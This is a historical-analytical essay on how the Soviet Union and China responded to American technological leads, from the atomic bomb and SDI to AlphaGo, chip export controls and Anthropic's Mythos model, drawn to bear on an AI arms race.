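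Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full programme. Its officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. The first chain reaction, in Chicago, came six months after Germany's decision, and most of the American effort came later. In its peak year the American project took 0.4 per cent of the country's output.

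The Allies did not learn that the German bomb project was far behind until November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left around the end of that year, when he heard that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilárd and other scientists petitioned the government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and reminded it that the original purpose had been defence against the Nazis. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

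*Are you really in a race?* calls the American race against Germany to build the atomic bomb a mistake and suggests that it brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That estimate is speculative, and the criticism is too harsh on the American decision to pursue the bomb in 1941, when Germany had not yet decided against building one. The mistake came later, when the Americans lacked good information about the German programme and judged it by Germany's scientific head start instead.

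Chinese or Russian planners could do the same with American AI. Unlike the Americans, who by 1943 were wrong to think Germany was ahead, they would be right that the United States is ahead, but they might wrongly infer a secret weapon from a commercial model. Learning later that the weapon did not exist might not end their own programme, which by then would have a budget, a staff and perhaps another enemy to justify it.

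## How the Soviet Union responded to American leads

Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond to an American lead several times during the Cold War. Four cases stand out: the atomic bomb in 1945, the missile advantage that Washington made public in 1961, the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, and the advantage in computers and precision weapons that grew through the 1970s and 1980s. These cases are closer to an American lead in AI than Sputnik was, because the United States was ahead and Moscow had to react. In each case, it matters whether the Soviet Union built weapons because of the American advance or was already developing them.

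### The atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before the United States had decided to build a bomb. In an unpublished paper, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material, but the German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of their work. That October, a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. The Soviet government did not act on it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, distrusted his own spies. An intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recalled that Beria suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on work that had no future.

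Joseph Stalin restarted the research on 28 September 1942. His order, *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1942), gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The project was still small in early 1945. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that it employed 1,000 people or fewer at the time. That May its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

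By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, had described the American plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet intelligence had also reported that the first test would take place on about 10 July 1945, six days before it actually did. Stalin therefore knew a great deal about the American lead but still did not treat it as urgent.

The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 changed Stalin's mind about the atomic bomb. Two weeks later he signed an edict creating a nine-man committee under Beria to direct all the work, from mining uranium to making the bomb. He also ordered Beria to organise more spying on foreign bomb programmes (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of a book by a veteran of that industry, describes this as the point at which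 a research project became a high-priority industrial effort.

The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country, but Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, according to figures Holloway gave the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Around half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, many in East Germany, because in 1945 the Soviet Union hadn't known where it would get enough.

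Kurchatov and Khariton were under pressure to be quick, so they copied the American plutonium bomb and tested their version on 29 August 1949. Americans were astonished that it came so soon, although Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying brought the date forward by a few years. Some kind of Soviet project would have existed without Hiroshima, since the laboratory was already running during the war. The best evidence that the American lead caused the crash programme is the programme's timing and sudden growth.

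Stalin worried that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He did not expect an American attack. He thought the next big war was 20 or 30 years away, and he knew from Fuchs that the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. He wanted his own bomb as soon as possible, and in the meantime he took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the American bomb did not intimidate him. A rival can therefore arm to protect its bargaining position, even if it doesn't expect the leader to attack.

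### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test alarmed Washington in turn. At the end of January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had recommended building one to Beria the previous summer, but he had put the proposal aside until they had tested the atomic bomb. As soon as he heard of Truman's announcement, he asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. In his covering letter, Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because the enemy would have it.

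At that point neither country had a design that worked. Moscow was matching a weapon that the United States had only announced.

The Soviet Union paid less attention to the first real American thermonuclear device, which the United States exploded in November 1952 with a yield of about ten megatons, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister after Stalin's death in March 1953, said that the Americans had probably carried out a thermonuclear test, but did not say how powerful it was. The doubt remained until Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris after another series of American tests in the spring of 1954. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists came up with the design themselves, though the American tests had encouraged them to look for one.

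By this stage the two countries were in a full arms race, with each responding to the other's new weapons by developing its own. A public announcement had also influenced Soviet leaders more than a much larger advance that they could not measure.

### The missile lead of 1961

In 1961 the Soviet leaders already knew that they were behind in long-range missiles. What they learned was that the Americans knew it too.

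Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled in a WGBH interview that the Kennedy administration had concluded by February or March that the missile gap was in America's favour. On 21 October he said so in a speech to business leaders in Virginia. According to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He later said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin.

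Gilpatric's speech exposed Nikita Khrushchev's best bluff during a Communist Party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied on 23 October that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union, to stormy applause, according to the congress record. A week later the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of at least 50 megatons. *Are you really in a race?* presents the test as part of the immediate response to Gilpatric, but it was planned before he spoke. Khrushchev had announced it when he opened the congress on 17 October, and a bomb of that size takes far longer to prepare than the nine days between the speech and the explosion.

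### Missiles for Cuba

The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba are better evidence of a response. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had only 38 launchers for intercontinental missiles. It had hundreds for medium-range missiles, but these could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. Moscow planned to put 40 of the shorter-range launchers in Cuba. This would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers that could hit American cities, without waiting for new intercontinental missiles.

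Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and equalise the balance of power. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives more weight to his opinion of Kennedy, arguing that he thought the president was weak and could be pushed around after Kennedy failed to overthrow Fidel Castro and performed poorly at their Vienna summit. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet says that Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in November 1962 and then bargain over Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. These explanations are compatible, since Khrushchev wanted the missiles in Cuba because of Soviet inferiority and thought he would get away with it because of his low opinion of Kennedy. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) concludes that he changed his mind about the likely American reaction while the deployment was under way.

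### The long build-up

After Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, the Soviet leadership decided that it had to match the United States in the number of nuclear weapons. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this had little to do with how many targets the armed forces needed to destroy. The leaders believed that Washington would not treat them as equals until they had as many weapons as the United States, or slightly more. In 1963, American intelligence expected Moscow to rely on missile defences instead.

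In mid-1961 the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American force levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. When the two countries froze their numbers in the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States still had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those it was still building. Counting launchers overstates Soviet strength, because by then the United States was fitting several warheads to many of its missiles. The total Soviet nuclear stockpile also grew, from roughly a tenth the size of the American one in the 1950s to an estimated 40,000 weapons in the mid-1980s, more than half of the world's total.

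Some of the Soviet build-up would have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union had been waiting for a better intercontinental missile and was always likely to build more once it had one. It ordered a new heavy missile, the R-36, in April 1962, six months before the Cuban crisis. But it ordered the lighter UR-100, which made up most of the later force, in March 1963, after the crisis. The American lead and the humiliation over Cuba therefore probably do more to explain why the build-up was so large than why it happened at all.

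The Soviet response also came late. Holloway describes a study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which found that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal, but by 1957 had enough hydrogen bombs to turn the country into a radioactive desert. Moscow did not try to match American numbers for several years after that, and then needed almost a decade to do it. Anyone looking for a response in the 1958 Soviet budget would have concluded that the American lead was doing no harm. For the same reason, the lack of a visible Chinese response to an American AI lead in 2026 is weak evidence that the lead is harmless.

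The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares today's competition in AI to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and argues for a rapid move to détente and AI arms control. The Soviet precedent gives little reason to expect a rapid move. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up.

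### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983, Reagan proposed a system to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. His administration turned the idea into a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars because much of it involved lasers and other weapons in space.

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Even a poor defence could do this if the United States struck first. A shield that could stop 200 warheads would hardly matter if the Soviet Union launched 5,000, but it could stop every remaining warhead if an American first strike had destroyed all but 150. The United States was also deploying new missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so Soviet leaders saw the shield as part of a wider effort to gain an advantage.

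*The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, criticizes most writing about SDI over the next two decades for relying on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses Soviet sources, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry and kept notes and copies of official documents.

These papers show that the private reaction was much slower than the public one. The commission that oversaw Soviet weapons production planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied the beam weapons that SDI was supposed to depend on and concluded that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had reason to be sceptical, since it had spent years working on a laser to shoot down warheads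 and had given up in 1978.

The Soviet defence industry still wanted its own programme. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. Most of the projects were older than SDI, so the response was smaller than it looked. The government had approved a laser weapon called Skif in 1976 and new defences for Moscow in 1978. The space package also included the Mir space station and navigation satellites, probably because their designers hoped for more reliable funding. The leadership did not commit to deploying anything. It wanted the technology for a layered defence by 1995 in case it needed one, so the programme was a hedge rather than an attempt to copy the American system.

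Skif shows what became of the more ambitious projects. In 1985 its designers were ordered to fly something quickly, so they built a spacecraft without the main laser. By the time it was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States to keep weapons out of space, and a Soviet test would have been embarrassing. In February 1987, officials cancelled most of the experiments on board. The spacecraft took off on 15 May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and it had no successor.

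The Soviet Union copied one American weapon directly in this period. In January and November 1984, the United States tested a rocket that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, Kontakt. It was outside SDI, and its designers argued that the Soviet Union had to develop systems like the American ones, which Podvig calls a proven argument. Within a two-year period, the government approved Kontakt but put off a decision about a more ambitious weapon that it had not seen tested.

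### The cheap answer

Gorbachev and Reagan nearly agreed on very large cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks failed because Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked its armed forces and industry for ways to defeat an American missile shield, and it approved their plans the following summer.

Most of the ideas used proven technology and cost relatively little. A missile is easiest to find while its engines are burning, so engineers proposed engines that would burn for a shorter time. They could also spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, or cover it with heat-absorbing material. One design gave the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Other projects would have attacked the American satellites directly.

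The Soviet Union put none of the missile countermeasures into service. It regarded them as contingency plans in case arms control failed or the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences. It also had time, because its next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Three related projects reached flight tests by 1990: two weapons against satellites, and a warhead that could glide through the atmosphere to avoid defences. Russia revived the gliding warhead after the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002.

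Podvig finds little support in the Soviet papers for the belief, held by many Americans, that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into concessions or bankrupted it. Most of the projects in the Soviet response already had budgets, and many existed only on paper, so they can't have added much to military spending. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, who examines the Reykjavik summit in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, thinks the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. But SDI also delayed arms control, because Moscow refused for years to cut its missiles while the American programme was unlimited. Moscow dropped that condition in 1987, once it had a cheap way to counter SDI, and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles that December.

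The Kataev papers are stronger evidence about weapons programmes than about Gorbachev's private fears, so they do not completely rule out Yonas's view. But they count heavily against the idea that SDI discouraged the Soviet Union from investing in missiles. Podvig also thinks that if the two governments had not begun to disarm, they would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not the American lasers worked. Diplomacy is a large part of why the hedge of 1985 did not become a real build-up.

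### Marshal Ogarkov and the computing gap

The American lead in computers emerged gradually. During the 1970s the United States began to connect sensors, computers and guided weapons so that its forces could find distant targets and hit each with one or two shots. The Assault Breaker project tried to apply this to tank columns far behind the front, where the Soviet Union would have kept its reinforcements in a European war. In June 1982 Israel, using many American weapons, destroyed most of Syria's Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon within a few hours.

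Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper Red Star in May 1984 that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effectiveness, and that adding to the nuclear arsenals was becoming pointless. He was gloomier in private. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled a conversation from 1983 in which Ogarkov said that American children played with computers while some offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. He thought the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

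The Soviet Union had already tried copying American computers, and this had not closed the gap. At the end of the 1960s it based its main family of civilian computers on the IBM System/360, announced in 1964. By the time Soviet factories were producing their versions in quantity, American companies had moved on to newer machines. Stealing a bomb design lets a country catch up for a while, because the design stays useful for decades. Copying a computer is less help, because the copy is a decade behind and the country still lacks the many competing firms that are designing the next one.

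The Soviet Union pursued some of the new technology while continuing to buy the tanks and nuclear missiles that its industry knew how to make. Officers wrote about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", their name for sensors combined with precision weapons, and engineers worked on some of the parts. Spies bought or stole Western electronics. In 1985 the government made computing a compulsory school subject, much as the United States had paid for science teaching after Sputnik, though many pupils learned it without a computer. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who had demanded new technology, lost his post as chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and historians still disagree about whether those demands were the reason.

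The Soviet Union eventually reformed its economy and cut its military. Gorbachev began to loosen the economy after he took power in 1985, and in December 1988 he announced that the armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people. The computing gap does not fully explain these changes, because oil prices had also collapsed, the war in Afghanistan was going badly and Gorbachev had convictions of his own. Podvig also finds that moving money from weapons to the civilian economy was not a prominent topic in internal discussions until about 1988, long after Ogarkov's warnings. The case does show that a government can recognise a dangerous lead and want to arm against it, but be unable to.

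### What the four cases have in common

| American lead | What Moscow knew | Main response | Was it already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb, 1945** | A great deal, through spies, but it saw no urgency before Hiroshima | A crash programme to copy the bomb | Yes, as a small research project |
| **Missiles, 1961** | That it was behind, and now that Washington knew | Missiles in Cuba, then a decade of building to match and pass American numbers | Partly: new missiles were coming, but the target of equal numbers followed Cuba |
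| **Missile defence, 1983** | The aims at once, the technical weaknesses within a few years | Research as a hedge, then plans for cheap countermeasures | Mostly |
| **Computers and precision weapons, 1970s and 1980s** | The main features, from its own officers | Partial copying and theft, then economic reform and military cuts | Partly |

Moscow tended to copy weapons the Americans had demonstrated, such as the atomic bomb and the satellite-killing rocket, and to hedge when a weapon was still speculative, as with SDI. If China and Russia respond to AI in the same way, forecasts about superintelligence are unlikely to make them arm heavily, but they might do so quickly after an American system had an unmistakable effect in a war.

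The hydrogen bomb is an exception, since it was still speculative in 1950 when Stalin ordered one within a month of Truman's announcement. The difference may be that Soviet scientists had told Beria in 1949 that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, whereas Velikhov's commission said that beam weapons were decades away. There was also no cheap way to counter a hydrogen bomb, while spinning a missile might protect it from a laser. A demonstration may matter mainly because it convinces leaders who distrust their own experts that a weapon is feasible, as Hiroshima convinced Beria.

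If that is right, Beijing's reaction to an American project to build superintelligence would depend heavily on whether Chinese researchers thought it could work, and on whether anyone could suggest a cheaper response than building superintelligence themselves. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, since the atomic bomb was demonstrated, feasible and hard to counter, while SDI was none of the three.

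### Few cases, all from one country

Four cases are also too few to give a reliable rate. If an American lead had only an even chance of prompting new Soviet weapons, four leads in a row would still all prompt them one time in 16. The cases are not independent either. Stalin's bomb led to Truman's hydrogen bomb, and officials who had lived through the humiliation of 1962 were still running the Soviet armed forces in the 1980s.

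Historians remember these leads partly because of the weapons that followed, so a list of famous cases probably exaggerates how often a lead has that effect. The race to the Moon was closer to a Sputnik in reverse than any of these cases. Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon, and in 1964 the Soviet Union secretly approved a landing of its own. Its Moon rocket failed on all four launches, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union abandoned the project and denied that it had been racing. It had spent heavily to copy an American project, but that project was civilian.

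In the 1970s, by contrast, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, though it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to a belief that the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Americans had demonstrated nothing new, yet Moscow did far more than hedge. Biological weapons were cheap enough to pursue in secret, which may be why an imaginary lead was enough to prompt the Soviet programme.

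All of these decisions also came from one authoritarian state with a planned economy. Stalin could send hundreds of thousands of people to mine uranium while the country was in ruins, and nobody could vote against it. In 1985 the defence industry presented Gorbachev with a huge programme, and the officials who doubted it had no alternative to offer. Such lobbying also happens in democracies, as the US Air Force's missile forecasts around 1960 showed. The precedents probably apply better to Russia, which inherited many of the Soviet Union's weapons designers and institutions, than to China, which has a much stronger civilian technology industry and can respond to an American lead in more ways.

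Most of the American leads were also in weapons. Only the computing lead was in a general-purpose technology that private companies developed and improved every year. It is the closest of the four to AI, and the one with the least evidence of what Soviet leaders said to each other when deciding how to respond.

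## How China has responded to American advances

In 1991 the United States destroyed much of Iraq's army in a few weeks with the kind of precision weapons that had worried Marshal Ogarkov. Chinese officers had reason to watch closely, because Iraq relied heavily on Soviet and Chinese equipment, and much of China's own equipment was no better.

In January 1993, Chinese strategy still centred on wearing down an invader in a long war. That month Jiang Zemin, who chaired the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, told the forces to prepare instead for local wars under high-technology conditions. China would have needed a new strategy even without the Gulf War, because the Soviet Union had collapsed in December 1991 and China no longer had to fear a Soviet invasion. But the Gulf War probably explains why the new strategy focused on technology.

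In 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had few ways to threaten them. As Kania explains in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of AI and the Chinese military, China's armed forces have concentrated since the 1990s on "trump card" weapons that exploit weak points in American battle networks. President Jiang Zemin wanted weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". The best known is the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, which entered service around 2010.

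These weapons are the best evidence that an American technological lead has caused China to arm. China mostly tried to offset American strength rather than build an equally good navy first. It also responded slowly, fielding the DF-21D nearly two decades after the Gulf War. Fear of the United States only partly explains the buildup. China also wanted to be able to take Taiwan by force, so it needed a way to keep American carriers at a distance even if it thought the United States posed no threat to China itself.

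### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best player in China, in three straight games. On 20 July that year, the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), citing The New York Times, reported that the Go defeat had given China a Sputnik moment. Newsweek (2019) attributes the phrase to Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. In a book extract on the Asia Society website, Lee points out how soon the plan followed Ke's last game. This is the nearest thing to a reverse Sputnik so far, but the order of events doesn't support the simplest version of the story.

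| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | An industrial plan, Made in China 2025, covers robots and intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The Chinese government issues a three-year plan for the AI industry |
| August 2016 | A national science plan calls for progress in AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes a plan for American AI research |
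| March 2017 | Baidu, the Chinese search company, starts to lead a new national laboratory for deep learning |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The Chinese government publishes its national AI plan |

Work on the plan had clearly begun before Ke's defeat, since a government could hardly agree on targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 across many ministries in the eight weeks between the defeat and the plan's release. Pan (2016) had already argued in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* that the spread of the internet, sensors and big data called for a new stage of AI research. The science ministry then adopted "AI 2.0" as a major national project. Kania (2017) described that project in *AlphaGo and Beyond* on 5 June, six weeks before the plan appeared.

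Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, because it came 16 months before the plan and before most of the Chinese government's AI policies. But Baidu's chief executive had been asking for a national "China Brain" programme since 2015, and Kania thinks later policies may partly reflect lobbying by companies like his. Chinese officials may also have imitated the American research plan of October 2016. AlphaGo probably made China's leaders pay more attention to AI and may have made their plan more ambitious. Sputnik had a similar effect on American missile programmes already under way.

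The Chinese public also had less chance to be alarmed than Americans did in 1957. Newsweek describes most of China as watching Ke lose, but censors had ordered websites not to broadcast the match live "in any form". Official media still covered the match widely, so the result was not secret.

The plan was mainly about industry, and was much closer to copying a civilian technology than to an arms programme. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for the AI industry by 2030, and called for more research and training. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes a country where every mid-sized technology company seemed to want to show off a self-driving car. The plan also covered national defence. It listed support for commanders' decisions, war-gaming and military equipment among the uses of AI, and civilian and military researchers were to share resources.

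Beijing also had reason to be confident. Chinese teams dominated a leading international computer vision contest in 2016 and 2017. LinkedIn counted 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and only 50,000 in China, but Kania found that China saw itself as close to catching up. A country that expects to catch up soon has less need for weapons to compensate for being behind.

### The Pentagon's offset, read in Beijing

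AlphaGo influenced the armed forces more directly. The PLA usually studies other countries' wars, but Kania reports that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol led to high-level military seminars. One was a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and the journal China Military Science published a summary of the discussion.

AlphaGo used one set of neural networks to judge the position on the board and another to choose moves. Officers saw a parallel with military command, which also involves assessing a battle and deciding what to do next. One Chinese commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. The comparison is flawed because a commander, unlike a Go player, has incomplete information, no fixed rules, and an enemy who tries to deceive him.

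By then the Pentagon had also announced the Third Offset Strategy, which it launched in November 2014 to find technologies that would restore the American military advantage. The first two offsets had used nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and precision weapons from the 1970s, to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army. The third relied on AI, robots and teams of people and machines.

Chinese military researchers followed American advances closely. They feared a "technological surprise attack" and another "generational gap" like the one the Gulf War had exposed. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Researchers also analysed Deep Green, a Pentagon project of the 2000s that was supposed to predict the course of a battle and suggest options to commanders.

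It is therefore hard to separate the PLA's reaction to AlphaGo from its reaction to the Pentagon's Third Offset, but the Third Offset probably mattered more. It was a declared military programme with China as one of its main targets, while AlphaGo was a sign that the technology might work.

After the United States demonstrated precision weapons in the Gulf War, China built missiles to keep American forces away by threatening the ships and bases those weapons depended on. The Pentagon turned to AI in the Third Offset partly to counter those missiles, and the PLA then turned to AI as well. This sequence is the strongest evidence of an arms race in the Chinese record. It has unfolded over more than 30 years, and most of the steps were responses to the other side's weapons or military plans, much more than to advances in civilian AI.

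### Intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists think that armed forces first acquired machines, then connected them through information technology, and will next depend on AI as much as they now depend on networks. The PLA calls this next stage "intelligentized warfare." Some theorists expect a battlefield "singularity," when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then supervise machines without approving each action.

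Kania found the PLA working on AI for drone swarms, intelligence analysis, war games and advice to commanders. Using swarms to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences would continue the trump-card approach of the 1990s. War games appeal to the PLA because it lacks recent combat experience and has trouble making its training realistic.

China also has domestic reasons to want military AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi Jinping's purges show that he distrusts his commanders, and that he hopes machines can make up for them. Xi appointed six members to the Central Military Commission in 2022, and five were gone by January 2026. If Lim is right, China would want AI that advises commanders even if American AI were no better than its own.

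Lim also searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper. The number of articles on AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number in which writers insisted that a human commander must have final authority rose faster, from 45 to 153. These keyword counts show that official interest in AI was growing for years before Mythos, though they can't reveal what officers think in private.

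Some of the officers' problems have little to do with how good American AI models are. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The officers and researchers who wrote them worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, vulnerable communications and poorly tested AI systems. AI has changed a great deal since then, but a better model would not give the PLA combat data or a network that the enemy cannot jam. Officers with these concerns would still want sensors, exercises and secure radios, whether the American lead was four months or nine months.

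PLA Daily has also covered more distant possibilities, including in a 2025 article on what AGI would mean for war. The article shows that Chinese officers take the idea seriously enough to discuss it, but it is much weaker evidence than a budget or an order for weapons.

### Chips and the pressure to be self-reliant

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in certain technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The following month the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and gave China's military modernisation as a reason. Chinese leaders could now learn from official statements, rather than infer from a new product, that Washington wanted a lead in AI for security reasons.

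China responded to American economic pressure by complaining to the World Trade Organization and spending heavily on its own chip industry. A state investment fund set up in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. China also applied economic pressure of its own in 2023, when it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

The controls also affect the armed forces. Bloomberg has reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips (recounted in Ukrainian by InternetUA, 2026). Two of the universities, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the group known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". So the military wants American technology and has reason to fear losing it.

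Export controls can alarm a country more than the lead they protect. If China could freely buy the best chips and models, it would be behind in developing the technology but could still use it, while a ban leaves it behind in both. Evidence that Beijing is reacting to the controls therefore does not show that it would react the same way to a lead without them. Beijing also has a reason to emphasise the controls, because complaining about unfair exclusion wins more sympathy abroad than admitting fear.

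### Mythos

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would withhold its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, the first Chinese reactions came from industry. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary, found that few observers loudly doubted the company's account. This matters because Chinese experts couldn't test the model, and the American lead would have worried them much less if they had dismissed the account as marketing.

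The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China were especially concerned about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software. Chinese banks, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software as American ones. Companies in the programme could learn about a flaw and fix it early, while Chinese companies would have to find it themselves and might stay exposed for longer. IDC expected attacks on China to become more varied, more efficient and harder to detect as capabilities like those of Mythos spread.

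So even a defensive programme can alarm Beijing, which has to trust that nobody will attack Chinese systems before their owners have fixed them.

Others were more concerned about business. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, joked that "collecting protection money makes money too", and feared that if American companies stopped selling their best models, weaker laboratories could no longer learn from them. In June a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If Chinese leaders believe this prediction, they will see building a similar model as a faster response than developing any new missile.

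Official and semi-official commentators agreed about the danger. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, writes that a complete blockade of advanced models, computing power and technical standards would gravely threaten China's national security. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, and recommends technology that China controls itself, better regulation at home and international cooperation. The article doesn't mention weapons, but it was written for foreign readers, so the omission is little evidence of what officials discuss privately. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that officials privately feared that somebody could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon.

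The most authoritative warning came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, summarises his argument that the two models mark a point at which AI makes it much easier to find software flaws and write malicious code. Chen called this a serious risk to the systems China's infrastructure depends on, but he didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

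Martin (2026) adds in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen's first concern was political, as he warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and threaten the Communist Party's control. Chen was also concerned about American technology controls and military uses of AI. A day later, the internet regulator published new AI guidance that treats loss of control over AI systems as a core risk. The guidance is not law, and officials had presumably prepared it before Chen's article appeared.

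Chen probably planned an earlier article on military AI before Anthropic announced Mythos. It appeared eight days after the announcement, on 15 April, which is China's annual National Security Education Day. In it, he described military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Trivium China (2026), a research firm, linked Beijing's growing urgency about military AI to the war in Iran, where American forces were using the technology.

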